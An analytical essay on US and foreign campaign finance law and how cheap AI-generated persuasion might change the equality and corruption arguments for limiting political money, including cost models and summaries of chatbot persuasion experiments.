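# Near-free AI persuasion and the case for limiting political influence

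## Limits on political money and the reasons given for them

Campaign finance law governs who may pay for politics, how much they may give or spend, and what they must disclose to the public. The core US law is the Federal Election Campaign Act, which Congress strengthened in 1974 after the Watergate scandal. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers it. Defenders of limits rely mainly on two arguments. The equality argument is that citizens should have roughly equal chances to influence politics, whatever their wealth. The corruption argument is that officials should not exchange political favors for money.

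People worked out both arguments when persuading voters was expensive. AI systems make part of that work very cheap. Near-free persuasion means AI-written messages or AI conversations that persuade voters at an extra cost per voter close to zero once the system exists, although reaching the voter may still cost money. Its effect on each argument depends on what that argument assumes. The easiest way to see those assumptions is to follow one sum of money from a donor to a policy.

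### From a donor to a policy

Suppose a business owner named Ruth has $1 million and wants Congress to keep a tax credit that her company relies on. Hale, a Senate candidate, has promised to defend it. For Ruth's money to affect the credit, Hale's campaign or an outside group has to spend it on messages that reach voters and change some of their votes. Hale then has to win the election and vote on the credit.

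Ruth's simplest option is to write Hale a check. The check would be a contribution, meaning money or anything of value given to a candidate, party or political committee, and federal law caps contributions. According to the FEC's *Contribution limits to nonconnected PACs*, an individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in 2025–2026, so Ruth could give Hale $7,000 across the primary and general elections and have $993,000 left.

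She can also give to Hale's party, up to $44,300 a year to its national committee and $10,000 a year to its committees in any one state. Parties and candidates often raise money together through a joint fundraising committee, which takes a single check and divides it among its members. In her dissent from the Supreme Court's decision in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan calculated that such a check for a presidential candidate could total $551,300, with $10,000 for each of fifty state committees, $44,300 for the national committee and $7,000 for the candidate. Many state committees then pass their shares to the national committee, often within a day or two. Until 2014, a separate cap on a donor's total giving, $123,200 for the 2013–2014 cycle, would have barred a check that large.

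On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the caps on a party's coordinated expenditures, meaning money it spends on a campaign by arrangement with the candidate. A party makes a coordinated expenditure when it pays for an ad after consulting the candidate or pays a bill that the campaign sends over. For a national party, the caps had ranged from $130,600 to $4,071,800 per Senate candidate, depending on the state. The party can now pay for Hale's ads, pollster and office rent without limit. A party memo quoted in Campaigns & Elections' *Supreme Court Strikes Down Campaign Finance Limits* advised campaigns to save their own money for where it counts most and let the party committee absorb costs such as polling and data modeling. If Ruth tells the party to spend her money on Hale, however, the law still counts it as a gift to Hale, and the $7,000 cap applies.

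The ruling does not help Ruth if she wants to work with the campaign. When an individual or outside group pays for an ad in coordination with a candidate, the law still treats the cost as a contribution to that candidate. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out a three-part test that covers who paid, what the message contains, and how the payer and the campaign dealt with each other. The last part requires no formal agreement and is met if the campaign asked for the ad or played a real part in choosing its audience.

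Ruth therefore has to spend the rest of her money where Hale has no say in it, and federal law doesn't cap that spending. One option is an independent expenditure, which openly supports or opposes a candidate and isn't arranged with any candidate. Ruth may spend any amount this way, though she may have to report it, according to the FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures*. She can also give to a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists only a few excluded givers, including foreign nationals and federal contractors, so Ruth's company can't give if it sells to the federal government. More money now goes through these uncapped routes than through the capped ones. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), a tally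 of FEC filings, put outside groups' spending on the 2026 House and Senate races at $3.69 billion, compared with $3.33 billion that the candidates raised themselves.

Most of this money leaves a public record. FEC rules require candidates, parties and political committees to report what they receive and spend, and a committee must itemize gifts from anyone who gives it more than $200 in a year. But a super PAC can take money from a nonprofit that does not have to name its own donors, so a donor can stay anonymous by giving through the nonprofit. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, has received at least $88 million from one such nonprofit since July 2024, CBS News reported.

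Federal law does not cap a campaign's total spending. Since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976, the Supreme Court has held that candidates, individuals and outside groups may spend as much as they like on their own campaigning. Candidates can still agree to a spending cap in return for public money. In presidential primaries, according to the FEC brochure *Public Funding of Presidential Elections*, the government matches up to $250 of each individual's contributions to a candidate who agrees to national and state spending limits and puts in no more than $50,000 of personal money. New York City runs a similar system. In its 2025 election, the major candidates accepted the limits, and spending by candidates fell. Super PACs and other outside groups spent $65 million, nearly double the previous record, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that favors tighter rules on political money.

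Political advertisers spent more than $12 billion in the 2026 cycle, according to figures from the tracking firm AdImpact reported in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026). That was 8 percent more than in 2024, a presidential year. Spending on ads by Republican candidates, including ads they coordinated with the party, rose by about 40 percent to $2.26 billion. Greenwood takes this as a sign of how eagerly Republicans used the June ruling, although the figure combines coordinated ads with those the candidates paid for alone.

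Exposure means that a voter receives a message or has a persuasive conversation, whether or not it changes the voter's mind. A donor might pay for a million exposures and change very few votes. The statistic most often cited for the power of money is that the higher-spending House candidate wins more than 90 percent of the time, according to OpenSecrets research cited by Fortune (2026). But donors like to back probable winners, so the figure could be high even if the ads had little effect.

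Suppose Hale wins and votes to keep the credit. Ruth's money may have persuaded voters to elect a man who already agreed with her, or Hale may have given her his vote in return for money he needed. The equality argument is about money's influence on voters and applies even if everyone involved is honest, while the corruption argument is about its influence on officials.

### The equality argument

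1. Citizens with similar ability and motivation should have similar chances to affect political outcomes, whatever their wealth.
2. Money buys influence over political outcomes.
3. People hold very unequal amounts of money.
4. So the law may limit the political use of money.

The claim about unequal money is the easiest to support. The 25 largest individual donors to the outside groups in Semblen's tally gave at least $1.03 billion, equal to more than a quarter of what those groups reported spending. MAGA Inc. raised 96 percent of its funds from donors who gave $1 million or more, according to a Brennan Center count cited by CBS News. Overall outside spending for 2026 was fairly close between the parties, with $1.91 billion on the Republican side and $1.71 billion on the Democratic side, but that balance doesn't give a citizen with $50 to donate any more say over which candidates and causes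 attract big money.

The argument depends on the causal claim that money buys influence. If Ruth's million changed no votes and gained her no access to politicians, her wealth would give her no political advantage to limit. The conclusion also depends on limits reducing unequal influence rather than just moving it elsewhere, which New York's experience with outside groups puts in some doubt.

US courts reject this argument as a ground for limiting spending. Voters and legislators can still find it convincing, and it would be relevant to what the law should be.

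### The corruption argument

1. Officials should not trade official acts for money.
2. Campaigning is expensive, so candidates need large sums from other people, and the need tempts them to trade.
3. A cap on each gift makes any single gift too small to be worth a trade.
4. So the law may cap gifts.

Quid pro quo corruption, the exchange of money for an official act, is the only kind of corruption that US courts now accept as a reason for limits. The courts do not accept undue influence, which is influence over or access to officials that comes from money without an explicit exchange. The Supreme Court has generally upheld reasonable caps on gifts to candidates on quid pro quo grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Political Campaign Contributions and Congress*.

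Kagan draws on the report of the Senate's Watergate committee to retell the case that helped bring about the 1974 limits. The Nixon administration had decided not to raise price supports for dairy farmers. After meeting industry leaders, Nixon changed his mind and had his aides tell the dairymen to reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign before the increase was announced. They agreed, and the money began to arrive after the announcement.

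Kagan's reasoning about the cap is that a donor's $7,000 probably buys nothing important from a candidate, whereas $551,300, nearly 80 times as much, might. But the cap does not make campaigns cheaper. Hale needs as much money as before and has to raise it in smaller donations, or hope that a super PAC will spend money on his behalf.

People also dispute how much corruption the limits prevent. The Supreme Court's majority pointed out that most states let parties coordinate freely with their state candidates, and that no evidence of corruption through such coordination had emerged. This is limited evidence against the party caps, because unwritten deals leave little trace and few deals get the scrutiny that a Senate committee gave Nixon's.

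### The case against limits

1. Reaching a large public costs money, so a limit on paying for speech is a limit on speech.
2. Voters can judge what they hear, so a person who pays for more messages takes nothing away from them.
3. Incumbents write the limits and then run for re-election under them.
4. So the law should leave people free to spend on political speech, and should deal with bribery by punishing bribes.

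The claim that paying for speech is part of speaking has influenced US law the most. A group that may spend only $10,000 can cover fewer issues, in less depth, for a smaller audience. The Supreme Court took this reasoning from *Buckley* and added that it is not for Congress to decide how much political speech is too much. On this view, the equality argument is fundamentally mistaken because it would restrict some citizens' speech to give others more relative influence. People who hold this view can still support caps on contributions to candidates, which the June ruling left in place.

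Recent elections offer some support for trusting voters. The Washington Examiner's *Midterm Countdown* (2026) reported that Republicans and their allies spent more than $100 million trying to save Senator John Cornyn of Texas, who lost his 2026 primary. In New York, most of the big outside money was spent against Zohran Mamdani, who won. These races show that voters can hear a great deal of paid persuasion and reject it. Nobody knows how the races would have gone without the money, so they don't show that its influence is weak.

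People have long suspected incumbents of using spending limits to protect themselves. A sitting senator is already known, while a challenger has to buy recognition, so a low spending cap hurts the challenger more. Lawmakers have also made exceptions that suit candidates. In 2014 Congress lifted the limits on what parties could spend with candidates on recounts and election lawsuits but kept the limits on advertising. The Supreme Court's majority found it hard to see how preventing corruption could explain the difference, since a candidate gains as much from a paid lawyer as from a paid ad.

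### What near-free persuasion could change

Most of these premises have nothing to do with technology. Cheaper messages don't change whether citizens deserve equal chances or whether officials may sell their votes, and they don't make Ruth any poorer. But AI does affect what money buys, which the equality argument depends on, and how much money candidates need, which the corruption argument depends on. AI can also weaken the case against limits, because a cap on money takes away less speech when speaking costs less, although it would still restrict paid reach.

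Near-free AI persuasion could strengthen either argument. If money that once paid writers and canvassers now pays for more exposures, each of Ruth's dollars may persuade more voters. That would increase both her advantage over a neighbor with $50 and her value to Hale.

Either reason for limiting political money could also stop applying once AI persuasion is nearly free. If the neighbor can persuade as many people with a laptop as Ruth can with $1 million, wealth no longer brings much influence. And if Hale can campaign for very little money, he has no reason to risk his career for a check.

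An argument for limits may also still hold but apply to different people. When messages are plentiful, something else becomes scarce, perhaps voters' attention or access to the best AI systems. Whoever controls it would then have the influence, such as a supplier (a company that builds or runs the AI systems used for persuasion). Hale might do favors for the supplier and ignore Ruth, and a $7,000 cap on Ruth's gifts would not prevent this.

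The two arguments could lead to different conclusions. Hale's temptation depends on what he believes money will do for him, so he could keep wanting Ruth's million for years after it had lost its power to sway voters.

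## Which reasons for limits courts accept

A legislature that caps political money may have to defend the cap in court. Judges ask what harm the cap prevents and whether it is tailored, meaning that it restricts no more speech than necessary. US judges have narrowed the acceptable harms to quid pro quo corruption, while courts in Canada, Australia and Europe still accept versions of the equality argument. Most of these judges ruled when reaching many voters took a lot of money, and that fact was part of the US justices' reasoning.

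### Buckley and the price of speech

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) set the framework that US judges still use for campaign finance limits. Groups ranging from the New York Civil Liberties Union to the American Conservative Union had challenged a 1974 law that capped both contributions and spending. An individual could give a candidate no more than $1,000 per election and spend no more than $1,000 a year on independent advocacy for or against that candidate. The law also capped what candidates could spend of their own money and what their campaigns could spend in total, which for most House candidates was $70,000 in the primary and another $70,000 in the general election.

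Defenders of the law argued that it regulated the conduct of giving and spending money and affected speech only incidentally. The justices answered that "virtually every means of communicating ideas" in a mass society costs money. Even a leaflet requires paper, printing and distribution, a rally usually requires a hall, and voters had come to depend on television and radio, which cost far more. A spending cap therefore makes a speaker cover fewer issues in less depth and reach fewer people. The justices compared a speaker under a cap to a driver who may go as far and as often as he likes on a single tank of gasoline. A full-page ad in a metropolitan newspaper cost $6,971.04 at the start of 1975, so anyone who bought even a quarter of a page to support a candidate would have committed a federal crime.

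They were more relaxed about caps on contributions. A donor expresses support for a candidate without explaining it, giving more adds no explanation, and it is the candidate who then speaks. A contribution cap therefore restricts the donor's speech only a little, and it becomes a serious problem only if it leaves candidates without the money for "effective advocacy." The 1974 figures suggested that it would not. Only about 5 percent of the $73.5 million that congressional candidates raised that year came in amounts above $1,000, and two Senate candidates had run large campaigns while limiting gifts to $100.

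The justices demanded a stronger justification for spending caps than for contribution caps, because spending caps restrict more speech. They accepted preventing corruption as a reason for the $1,000 contribution cap. Candidates without a fortune had to rely on other people's money, and they needed more of it as mass media, mailings and polling became more important. The justices thought bribery laws caught only the most blatant deals. They called disclosure "only a partial measure," since Congress could reasonably believe that large gifts would corrupt even if disclosed. They also accepted preventing the appearance of corruption as a reason, because it could erode public confidence in government.

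The justices held that preventing corruption did not justify the cap on independent spending. A supporter who acts without consulting the candidate may waste the money or even hurt the campaign, so such spending is a poor way to buy a favor. The justices wrote that it did not "presently appear" to pose dangers comparable to those of large contributions, and the word "presently" implied that later evidence could change that judgment. They rejected equality as a reason for limits, writing that the idea that government may restrict some people's speech to raise the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment." They also doubted that equal budgets would give candidates equal chances, because a spending ceiling handicaps a candidate whom few voters have heard of.

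Whitaker (2003), in *Campaign Finance Regulation Under the First Amendment*, a survey for the Congressional Research Service, describes a compromise in which campaign spending is a form of speech, but the Constitution does not require an absolutely free political marketplace, because corruption would follow without some regulation.

### Distortion, accepted and then rejected

Six justices accepted something close to the equality argument in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990). Michigan barred corporations from using their general funds to support or oppose state candidates, and the Chamber wanted to buy a newspaper ad for a candidate in a special election. The justices upheld the ban, holding that spending corporate wealth on elections could distort them. They reasoned that state law helps companies accumulate wealth, for example by limiting their owners' liability, and that a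 company's treasury grows with its commercial success, whatever the public thinks of its politics.

The majority denied that it was equalizing speakers. It wanted spending to reflect real public support for the ideas behind it. But a rich individual's fortune is no better a guide to public support than a company's treasury, and *Buckley* protected the individual's spending. Under the two decisions together, Ruth could spend $1 million of her own money on ads for Hale, while a state could forbid her company to spend anything on them.

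In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), five justices resolved the conflict by overruling *Austin*. A conservative nonprofit corporation had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on video-on-demand during the 2008 primaries, when federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that newspapers and broadcasters are corporations too, so a government that could ban speech to prevent distortion could in principle ban their editorials.

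The majority also held that independent spending, by anyone, does not give rise to corruption or its appearance. This settled, as a matter of law, the question *Buckley* had left open. When Montana's supreme court cited the state's own history of corporate corruption to uphold a ban on corporate spending, the US Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2012 without hearing argument. A federal appeals court had already concluded in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* (2010) that if independent spending can't corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that only spends independently. That ruling led to super PACs. Eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* did uphold disclosure requirements.

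Arizona then tried to reduce inequality by adding money instead of capping it. The state gave a lump sum to candidates for state office who accepted public funding. If a privately funded opponent and his outside supporters together spent more than that, the state gave the publicly funded candidate roughly a dollar for each extra dollar, up to a ceiling. In *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011), five justices struck down the extra payments. They reasoned that a candidate might hold back from buying ads if doing so brought his rival more public money. They held that the goal of the law, which the state agency's own website had described as to "level the playing field," could not justify that burden on speech. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that Arizona had silenced nobody and had paid for more speech.

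A state may still offer public money in return for spending limits, but it may not tie the amount to what a rival spends. In *Davis v. FEC* (2008), the Court also rejected a federal rule that relaxed contribution caps for candidates whose opponents financed their own campaigns.

### How corruption came to mean a trade

The justices still accepted preventing corruption as a reason for limits, but they changed both what counted as corruption and how much evidence a government needed. In *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), Missouri defended its contribution caps with newspaper reports and a legislator's affidavit. The Court found this sufficient. It wrote that courts should demand more evidence for a novel or implausible harm, and that the danger of large gifts was neither.

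In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), five justices struck down the cap on a donor's total giving. Shaun McCutcheon had given to 16 federal candidates and wanted to give 12 more amounts within the limit for each candidate. In *Buckley*, the Court had upheld an earlier version of the cap in a single paragraph, calling it a "quite modest restraint" that stopped donors from evading that limit. Chief Justice John Roberts, in the controlling opinion in *McCutcheon*, held that only preventing quid pro quo corruption could justify such a cap. He thought it normal in a democracy for donors to support candidates who share their views, and for officials to respond to their concerns.

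*FEC v. Ted Cruz for Senate* (2022) demanded more evidence than the Missouri case, where a plausible mechanism for corruption had been enough. Senator Cruz had lent his 2018 campaign $260,000, and federal law let a campaign use gifts received after the election to repay no more than $250,000 of such a loan. The government argued that these gifts are especially dangerous because the donor already knows who won and the money goes to the winner personally. Three justices agreed. The other six rejected the argument, noting that most states had no such rule and that the government had not produced a case of a corrupt repayment.

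### The party-spending case of 2026

In *NRSC v. FEC*, the Republican committees for the Senate and the House and two Republican candidates, including JD Vance, then running for the Senate, challenged the caps on coordinated party spending as unconstitutional. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the Trump administration agreed with them, so the justices appointed a private lawyer to defend the law. Democratic Party committees also defended it. The Court had upheld the same caps by one vote in 2001, in *Colorado II*.

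Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, considered four interests that might justify the caps. In 1974, Congress had wanted to reduce campaign spending that it thought wasteful. Nobody defended that purpose in 2026, and Kavanaugh called it a "flatly impermissible basis for restricting speech." In the same passage he dismissed leveling, because Congress may not restrict spending to make contests between candidates more equal or to raise or lower the influence of particular groups.

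Another possible worry was that a party could use its money to control its own candidates. Kavanaugh replied that this misunderstands what parties are. He borrowed Justice Clarence Thomas's view that when a party sways its officials, it has simply succeeded in arguing for its ideas.

The majority then ruled out influence, access, ingratiation and gratitude as grounds for limiting campaign money, although *Colorado II* had counted donors' undue influence as a form of corruption. In her dissent, Kagan argued that the holding of *Colorado II* had never depended on undue influence and that the phrase had appeared only in a parenthesis. She did not defend it as a ground for limits.

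The majority took the remaining interest, preventing circumvention, seriously. A donor might get around the $7,000 limit by giving to Hale's party, which could then spend the money on him. But the majority held that this threatens quid pro quo corruption only when the donor directs the money. If Ruth gives to the party and merely hopes that Hale will benefit, the party decides how to use the money, and any gratitude Hale owes is spread among several people.

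Kavanaugh wrote that three rules already guard against directed gifts. The first is the basic limit on gifts to a candidate. The second, the earmarking rule, applies that limit to money that Ruth gives the party with any "designation, instruction, or encumbrance" in Hale's favor. Third, disclosure rules put her payments and the party's spending online, where investigators can compare them. The majority considered the party caps a fourth layer of protection that restricted a great deal of speech for little gain.

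The Court also decided that the government should lose when the evidence is thin. Kavanaugh wrote, quoting *McCutcheon*, that the Court had "never accepted mere conjecture" as a justification for restricting speech, and he counted the lack of corruption cases in states without party caps against the federal government. The phrase originally came from the Missouri case, where the justices went on to accept fairly modest evidence, but by 2026 the Court was using it to strike down a law.

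Kagan agreed that quid pro quo corruption is the harm to prevent, but she disputed the claim that the other rules prevent it. Earmarking rules stop a donor from instructing the party, she argued, but a corrupt deal needs no such instruction. Suppose a presidential candidate tells a business owner, "If you give money to my Victory Fund, I will subsidize your latest venture." The owner sends a check for $551,300 without saying how to use it. Most of the money reaches the national party, which can now pay the candidate's bills. The candidate has sold a subsidy for far more than the $7,000 limit, and no one has broken the earmarking rule. She thought disclosure was even weaker, because a public record shows the size of a gift but not what the donor got for it. The Court had made the same point in *Buckley* in 1976.

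Kavanaugh answered that *McCutcheon* had already considered joint fundraising committees and found that any agreement to steer money to a candidate would trigger the earmarking rule. Kagan replied that *McCutcheon* had examined one hypothetical scheme, in which the donor did give illegal instructions. She also recalled that the controlling opinion in that 2014 case had called it "divorced from reality" to imagine a donor writing a $500,000 check to a committee made up of a candidate, a national party and most of its state parties. That prediction was itself conjecture, and it proved wrong. In 2024 Kamala Harris's joint committee included 50 state parties, Donald Trump's included 48, and both received maximum contributions.

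The majority also argued that the caps on parties were helping to strengthen outside groups, a reason that had little to do with corruption. Political action committees raised more than $15.7 billion in the 2024 cycle, while parties raised $2.7 billion. Kagan objected to this argument coming from a Court whose own decisions had led to super PACs. She also doubted that the caps were keeping parties from being healthy.

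Nobody in the case had challenged the basic contribution limit, and all nine justices treated it as valid. The coordination rule for outside groups also survives, so if Ruth arranges with Hale to pay for his AI system, her payment still counts as a contribution.

### If speech no longer costs much

Kavanaugh opened with the sentence from *Buckley* about the cost of communicating ideas and concluded from it that caps on party spending "necessarily" restrict speech. He did not ask whether the sentence was as true in 2026 as in 1976. In its original form, the sentence covered both the cost of making a message and the cost of delivering it.

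AI mainly reduces the cost of making the message. Suppose a group may spend B dollars. Each version of its message costs m dollars to produce, and each delivery to one voter costs d dollars. If it produces v versions, it can reach N voters:

N = (B − v × m) / d

In an invented example, a group has a spending cap of $10,000. It pays $2,000 to produce each version of a message and 10 cents to deliver it to each person. If the group writes four versions, it has $2,000 left for delivery and reaches 20,000 people. If AI cuts the production cost to almost nothing, the group can write as many versions as it likes and reach 100,000 people with the same $10,000. This would remove only some of the losses that the justices described. The group could discuss every issue, in as much depth as voters will tolerate, but the cap would still limit its audience to 100,000 people unless it found free ways to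 reach more.

If AI makes persuasion nearly free, a defender of limits can argue that caps restrict less speech. In *Buckley*, the justices stressed that the 1974 spending caps were "substantial rather than merely theoretical restraints," which implies that the size of the burden matters. The argument works best for contribution caps. In *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006), the Court struck down Vermont's contribution caps of $200 to $400 per two-year cycle, partly because they seemed likely to keep challengers from running competitive campaigns. If challengers can compete on less money, a lower cap passes that test. *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000) also helps, because the justices refused to tie the constitutional minimum to inflation and asked whether candidates could still make themselves heard.

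The same defender can also cite Kagan, who wrote in a footnote that a dollar goes further in a race for lower office, so a donor can buy a favor there with a smaller gift. If AI makes every dollar go further, a $3,500 contribution may become more tempting to a candidate, and Congress would have a reason to lower the cap.

Spending limits face an older obstacle, which is that a light burden on speech does not save a law that lacks an acceptable purpose. The justices in *Buckley* discussed two laws the Court had already struck down, a ban on election-day editorials and a rule that newspapers must print a candidate's reply to criticism. Both restricted speech much less than the $1,000 spending cap at issue in *Buckley*. Since *Citizens United*, there has been no acceptable purpose for limiting independent spending. Cheaper media have also pushed the justices toward more protection for speech.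 Kennedy predicted in 2010 that blogs and social networks might soon matter as much as television, and he objected that the ban on corporate spending would reach even a blog post if a company paid for it.

An opponent of limits can argue that the same fall in costs makes contribution caps unnecessary. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court justified the cap partly by the expense of modern campaigning, which forced candidates to depend on large donors. If campaigning becomes cheap, candidates depend less on those donors, and the government may be restricting speech to prevent a danger that has faded.

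The opponent can also argue that a dollar cap now restricts the wrong people. A union that pays canvassers to visit homes would reach the cap quickly, while a donor who runs AI conversations with as many voters might never come near it. In *Buckley* the justices rejected the cap on independent spending partly because of a similar gap. That cap applied only to ads with express words such as "vote for" or "defeat," so anyone could avoid it by choosing other words. The justices saw no substantial interest in a rule that stopped some attempts to buy influence but allowed equally large ones.

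Recent decisions suggest that the justices would be open to this argument. In *McCutcheon* and *NRSC* the majority held that the internet had made disclosure more effective, and that this made stricter rules, including the limits at issue, harder to justify. The government had the burden of showing that the limits were still necessary.

The argument is weaker against the basic contribution limit than it looks. A corrupt trade requires only that a candidate wants the money, whatever he plans to do with it. Hale may need it for airtime or staff, or he may want a balance large enough to scare off rivals. Candidates for Congress raised $3.33 billion for the 2026 elections, when AI writing tools were already cheap, so the government would not have to rely on conjecture to show that they still wanted donations. If demand for donations fell sharply, courts would probably strike down the rules that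 merely protect the basic limit before the basic limit itself, because the Court has already rejected two of those rules as disproportionate. In the United States, cheap persuasion is more likely to make lower contribution caps easier for legislatures to defend, while spending limits would remain unconstitutional however cheap persuasion became.

### Courts that accept equality

The burden on speech matters more where judges accept equality as a reason for limits, because they then weigh one against the other. Canada's leading case began when Stephen Harper, later the prime minister, challenged federal limits on election advertising by people and groups other than candidates and parties. In 2004 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the limits, with three judges dissenting in part. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Harper v Canada (2004)*, Justice Michel Bastarache wrote that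 the limits kept the most affluent citizens from monopolizing election debate and so depriving their opponents of a reasonable chance to speak. He described the aim as a level playing field, the purpose that US justices forbid.

Bastarache also required less proof. Social scientists disagreed about how much advertising sways voters, and he held that Parliament could act on a "reasoned apprehension" of harm. Under that standard, a legislature could limit AI persuasion before researchers had settled how well it works. The American standard would require it to wait for evidence about trades between donors and officials.

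Canadian judges do not approve every limit meant to promote equality. Ontario had extended its third-party spending limits to the whole year before an election period, capping each group at $600,000 in total and $24,000 in any one district. Parties were capped at $1 million, but only in the last six months of that year. In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Working Families Coalition (Canada) Inc* (2025), five of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges struck the provision down for violating the right to vote. They held that a limit violates that right if it gives any political actor a disproportionate voice, and that this one allowed parties to drown out everyone else for a year of legislative activity.

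The majority struck down Ontario's limits but reaffirmed the egalitarian model of elections, as McCarthy Tétrault's *Supreme Court of Canada Strikes Down Ontario's Third-Party Ad Spending Limits* (2025) explains. Mach (2025), in *Third-party spending limits in Ontario election rules breaches Charter*, reported that the majority considered the province's aim pressing, and that a dissent warned of well-funded groups drowning out other voices. The province lost because a less restrictive limit could have achieved its aim. Li (2025), in *Supreme Court concludes limits on third-party spending for political advertising*, notes that a six-month limit would still have worked. York University's *The Right to Know* (2025) traces the reasoning to *Harper* and to the earlier *Libman v. Quebec* (1997), in which the judges accepted the aim of limiting wealthy voices in a referendum but rejected Quebec's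 rules as too strict. In these cases, equality can be a reason to uphold a limit or to strike one down, since voters need to hear from people who aren't running for office.

Schmitz (2025) reported in *Split SCC strikes down 3rd-party political ad spending limits* that the majority in the Ontario case did not think low-cost advertising made up for the harm of the limit. A government that defends a spending cap by arguing that AI has made speech nearly free would face the same objection. A group may be able to produce thousands of messages under the cap and still lack the money to get them to the public.

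Australia's High Court also accepts equality as a reason for limits. In *McCloy v New South Wales* (2015), it upheld the state's caps on political donations and its ban on donations from property developers, both of which the developer Jeff McCloy had challenged. Four judges wrote that an equal opportunity to take part in political sovereignty is an aspect of the representative democracy that the Australian constitution guarantees, and they contrasted this view with the American one. They also accepted a wider idea of corruption, which included officials becoming so dependent on wealthy patrons that they stop deciding questions on the merits. The court still requires governments to justify the level of a cap. In 2019 it struck down a law that cut New South Wales's spending cap for third-party campaigners roughly in half, because the state had not shown that it needed the lower figure.

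The European Court of Human Rights came closest to the question that AI raises. British law bans paid political advertising on television and radio, and in 2005 the body that cleared television ads refused one from the campaign group Animal Defenders International. In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), the court upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The majority agreed that Britain could protect public debate from wealthy groups that would otherwise buy access to the most influential medium. They also considered it important that the group could still use newspapers, posters, demonstrations and the internet.

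The group had replied that a ban on broadcast ads made little sense when campaigners could reach people online. The judges found no evidence that influence had shifted from broadcasting to the internet enough to undermine the ban. A later court could decide differently if online AI conversations came to sway more voters than television ads do, because wealthy groups could then buy influence through a medium the ban did not cover.

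## Which costs of persuasion AI removes

AI conversations can replace television only if campaigns can afford to get voters into them. The useful measure is the cost per persuaded voter, which is the cost of one exposure divided by the share of exposed people whose position it changes. If an exposure costs 10 cents and changes one mind in a thousand, each persuaded voter costs $100.

### Four parts of one exposure

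An exposure has up to four costs. Someone has to make the message. If the persuasion takes the form of a conversation, someone has to hold up the campaign's side of it. The campaign has to reach the voter, for example by buying airtime or sending a text. It also has to win the voter's attention, because most people ignore most political messages. Put together:

Cost per persuaded voter = (v × m / E + h + d / a) / p

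As in the spending-cap example, v is the number of versions, m the cost of making each one and d the cost of reaching one person. The first term divides the production cost by E, the number of exposures. The cost of holding one conversation is h, which is zero for an ad. The share of people reached who give the message their attention is a, so a campaign that gets one listener out of every hundred people has to pay to reach a hundred people for each listener. The share of exposed people whose position changes is p.

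AI has already made m very small. Push Digital Group, a Republican firm, uses AI to create hundreds of ad variants for clients automatically, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025). Video has become cheap too. In the Texas Senate primary, Ken Paxton paid for an AI-made clip of John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, and Cornyn responded with a fully AI-generated video, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*.

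Campaigns also spend money finding out which message works. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republican campaigns that predict how people will respond to an ad by polling AI-simulated voters from a company called Aaru. Strategists who have used Aaru say it is much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling, but their praise is weak evidence that the simulations identify the ads that change real votes.

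AI saves a campaign more on production per view when each version of an ad has a smaller audience. Suppose an ad costs $50,000 to make and 10 million people see it. Production adds half a cent to each view, so making the ad for nothing saves very little. If the campaign instead wants 1,000 versions at $50,000 each, and each has an audience of 10,000, production comes to $5 a view. Hardly any campaign would pay that, but AI makes the plan possible by cutting the cost of producing each version.

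The saving on h is larger. A five-minute conversation with a voter costs $1.67 in wages if the canvasser earns $20 an hour, not counting the walk to the next door. An AI conversation of similar length cost about 5 cents in 2025.

### Two experiments on chatbots and videos

The 5-cent figure is one part of the most complete estimate so far of what AI persuasion costs. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total, then tried to recruit members of the public to talk with a chatbot.

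The first experiment ran in December 2024 on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Some participants watched an unrelated video. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher who described good students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The rest had a typed conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic, which introduced itself as a human to half of them and as an AI to the other half. The researchers based its instructions on training materials from earlier door-to-door canvassing studies, and told it to use simple language, listen, acknowledge emotions and answer objections. The median participant typed about 100 words and the chatbot about 260.

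Both the teacher and the chatbot raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points compared with the unrelated video. Five weeks later, about 5 points of the gain remained in both groups. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI.

A three-minute video is much longer than a normal political ad, so the second experiment used real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It covered tuition, transgender people's use of restrooms and, to include a conservative position, opposition to a $15 minimum wage. The ads and the chatbot won over nearly equal shares of people, and the ads did better by 0.06 points on the five-point agreement scale. Experiments with newer models have since found chatbots more persuasive than ads, which would raise p for conversations.

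### From the experiment to a price per voter

Survey researchers can make people watch a video and tell them to watch closely, but campaigns have to pay for an audience, and many of the people they reach are waiting to watch something else.

To allow for this, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would survive in a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip. The guesses ran from 1 percent to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. The researchers used the lowest guess, because field studies often find very small effects and experts tend to overrate persuasion. One percent of the lasting 5 pp effect is 0.05 pp, or one person in 2,000. Campaign professionals put the price of such ads in the 2024 election at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents a view:

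$0.05 / 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

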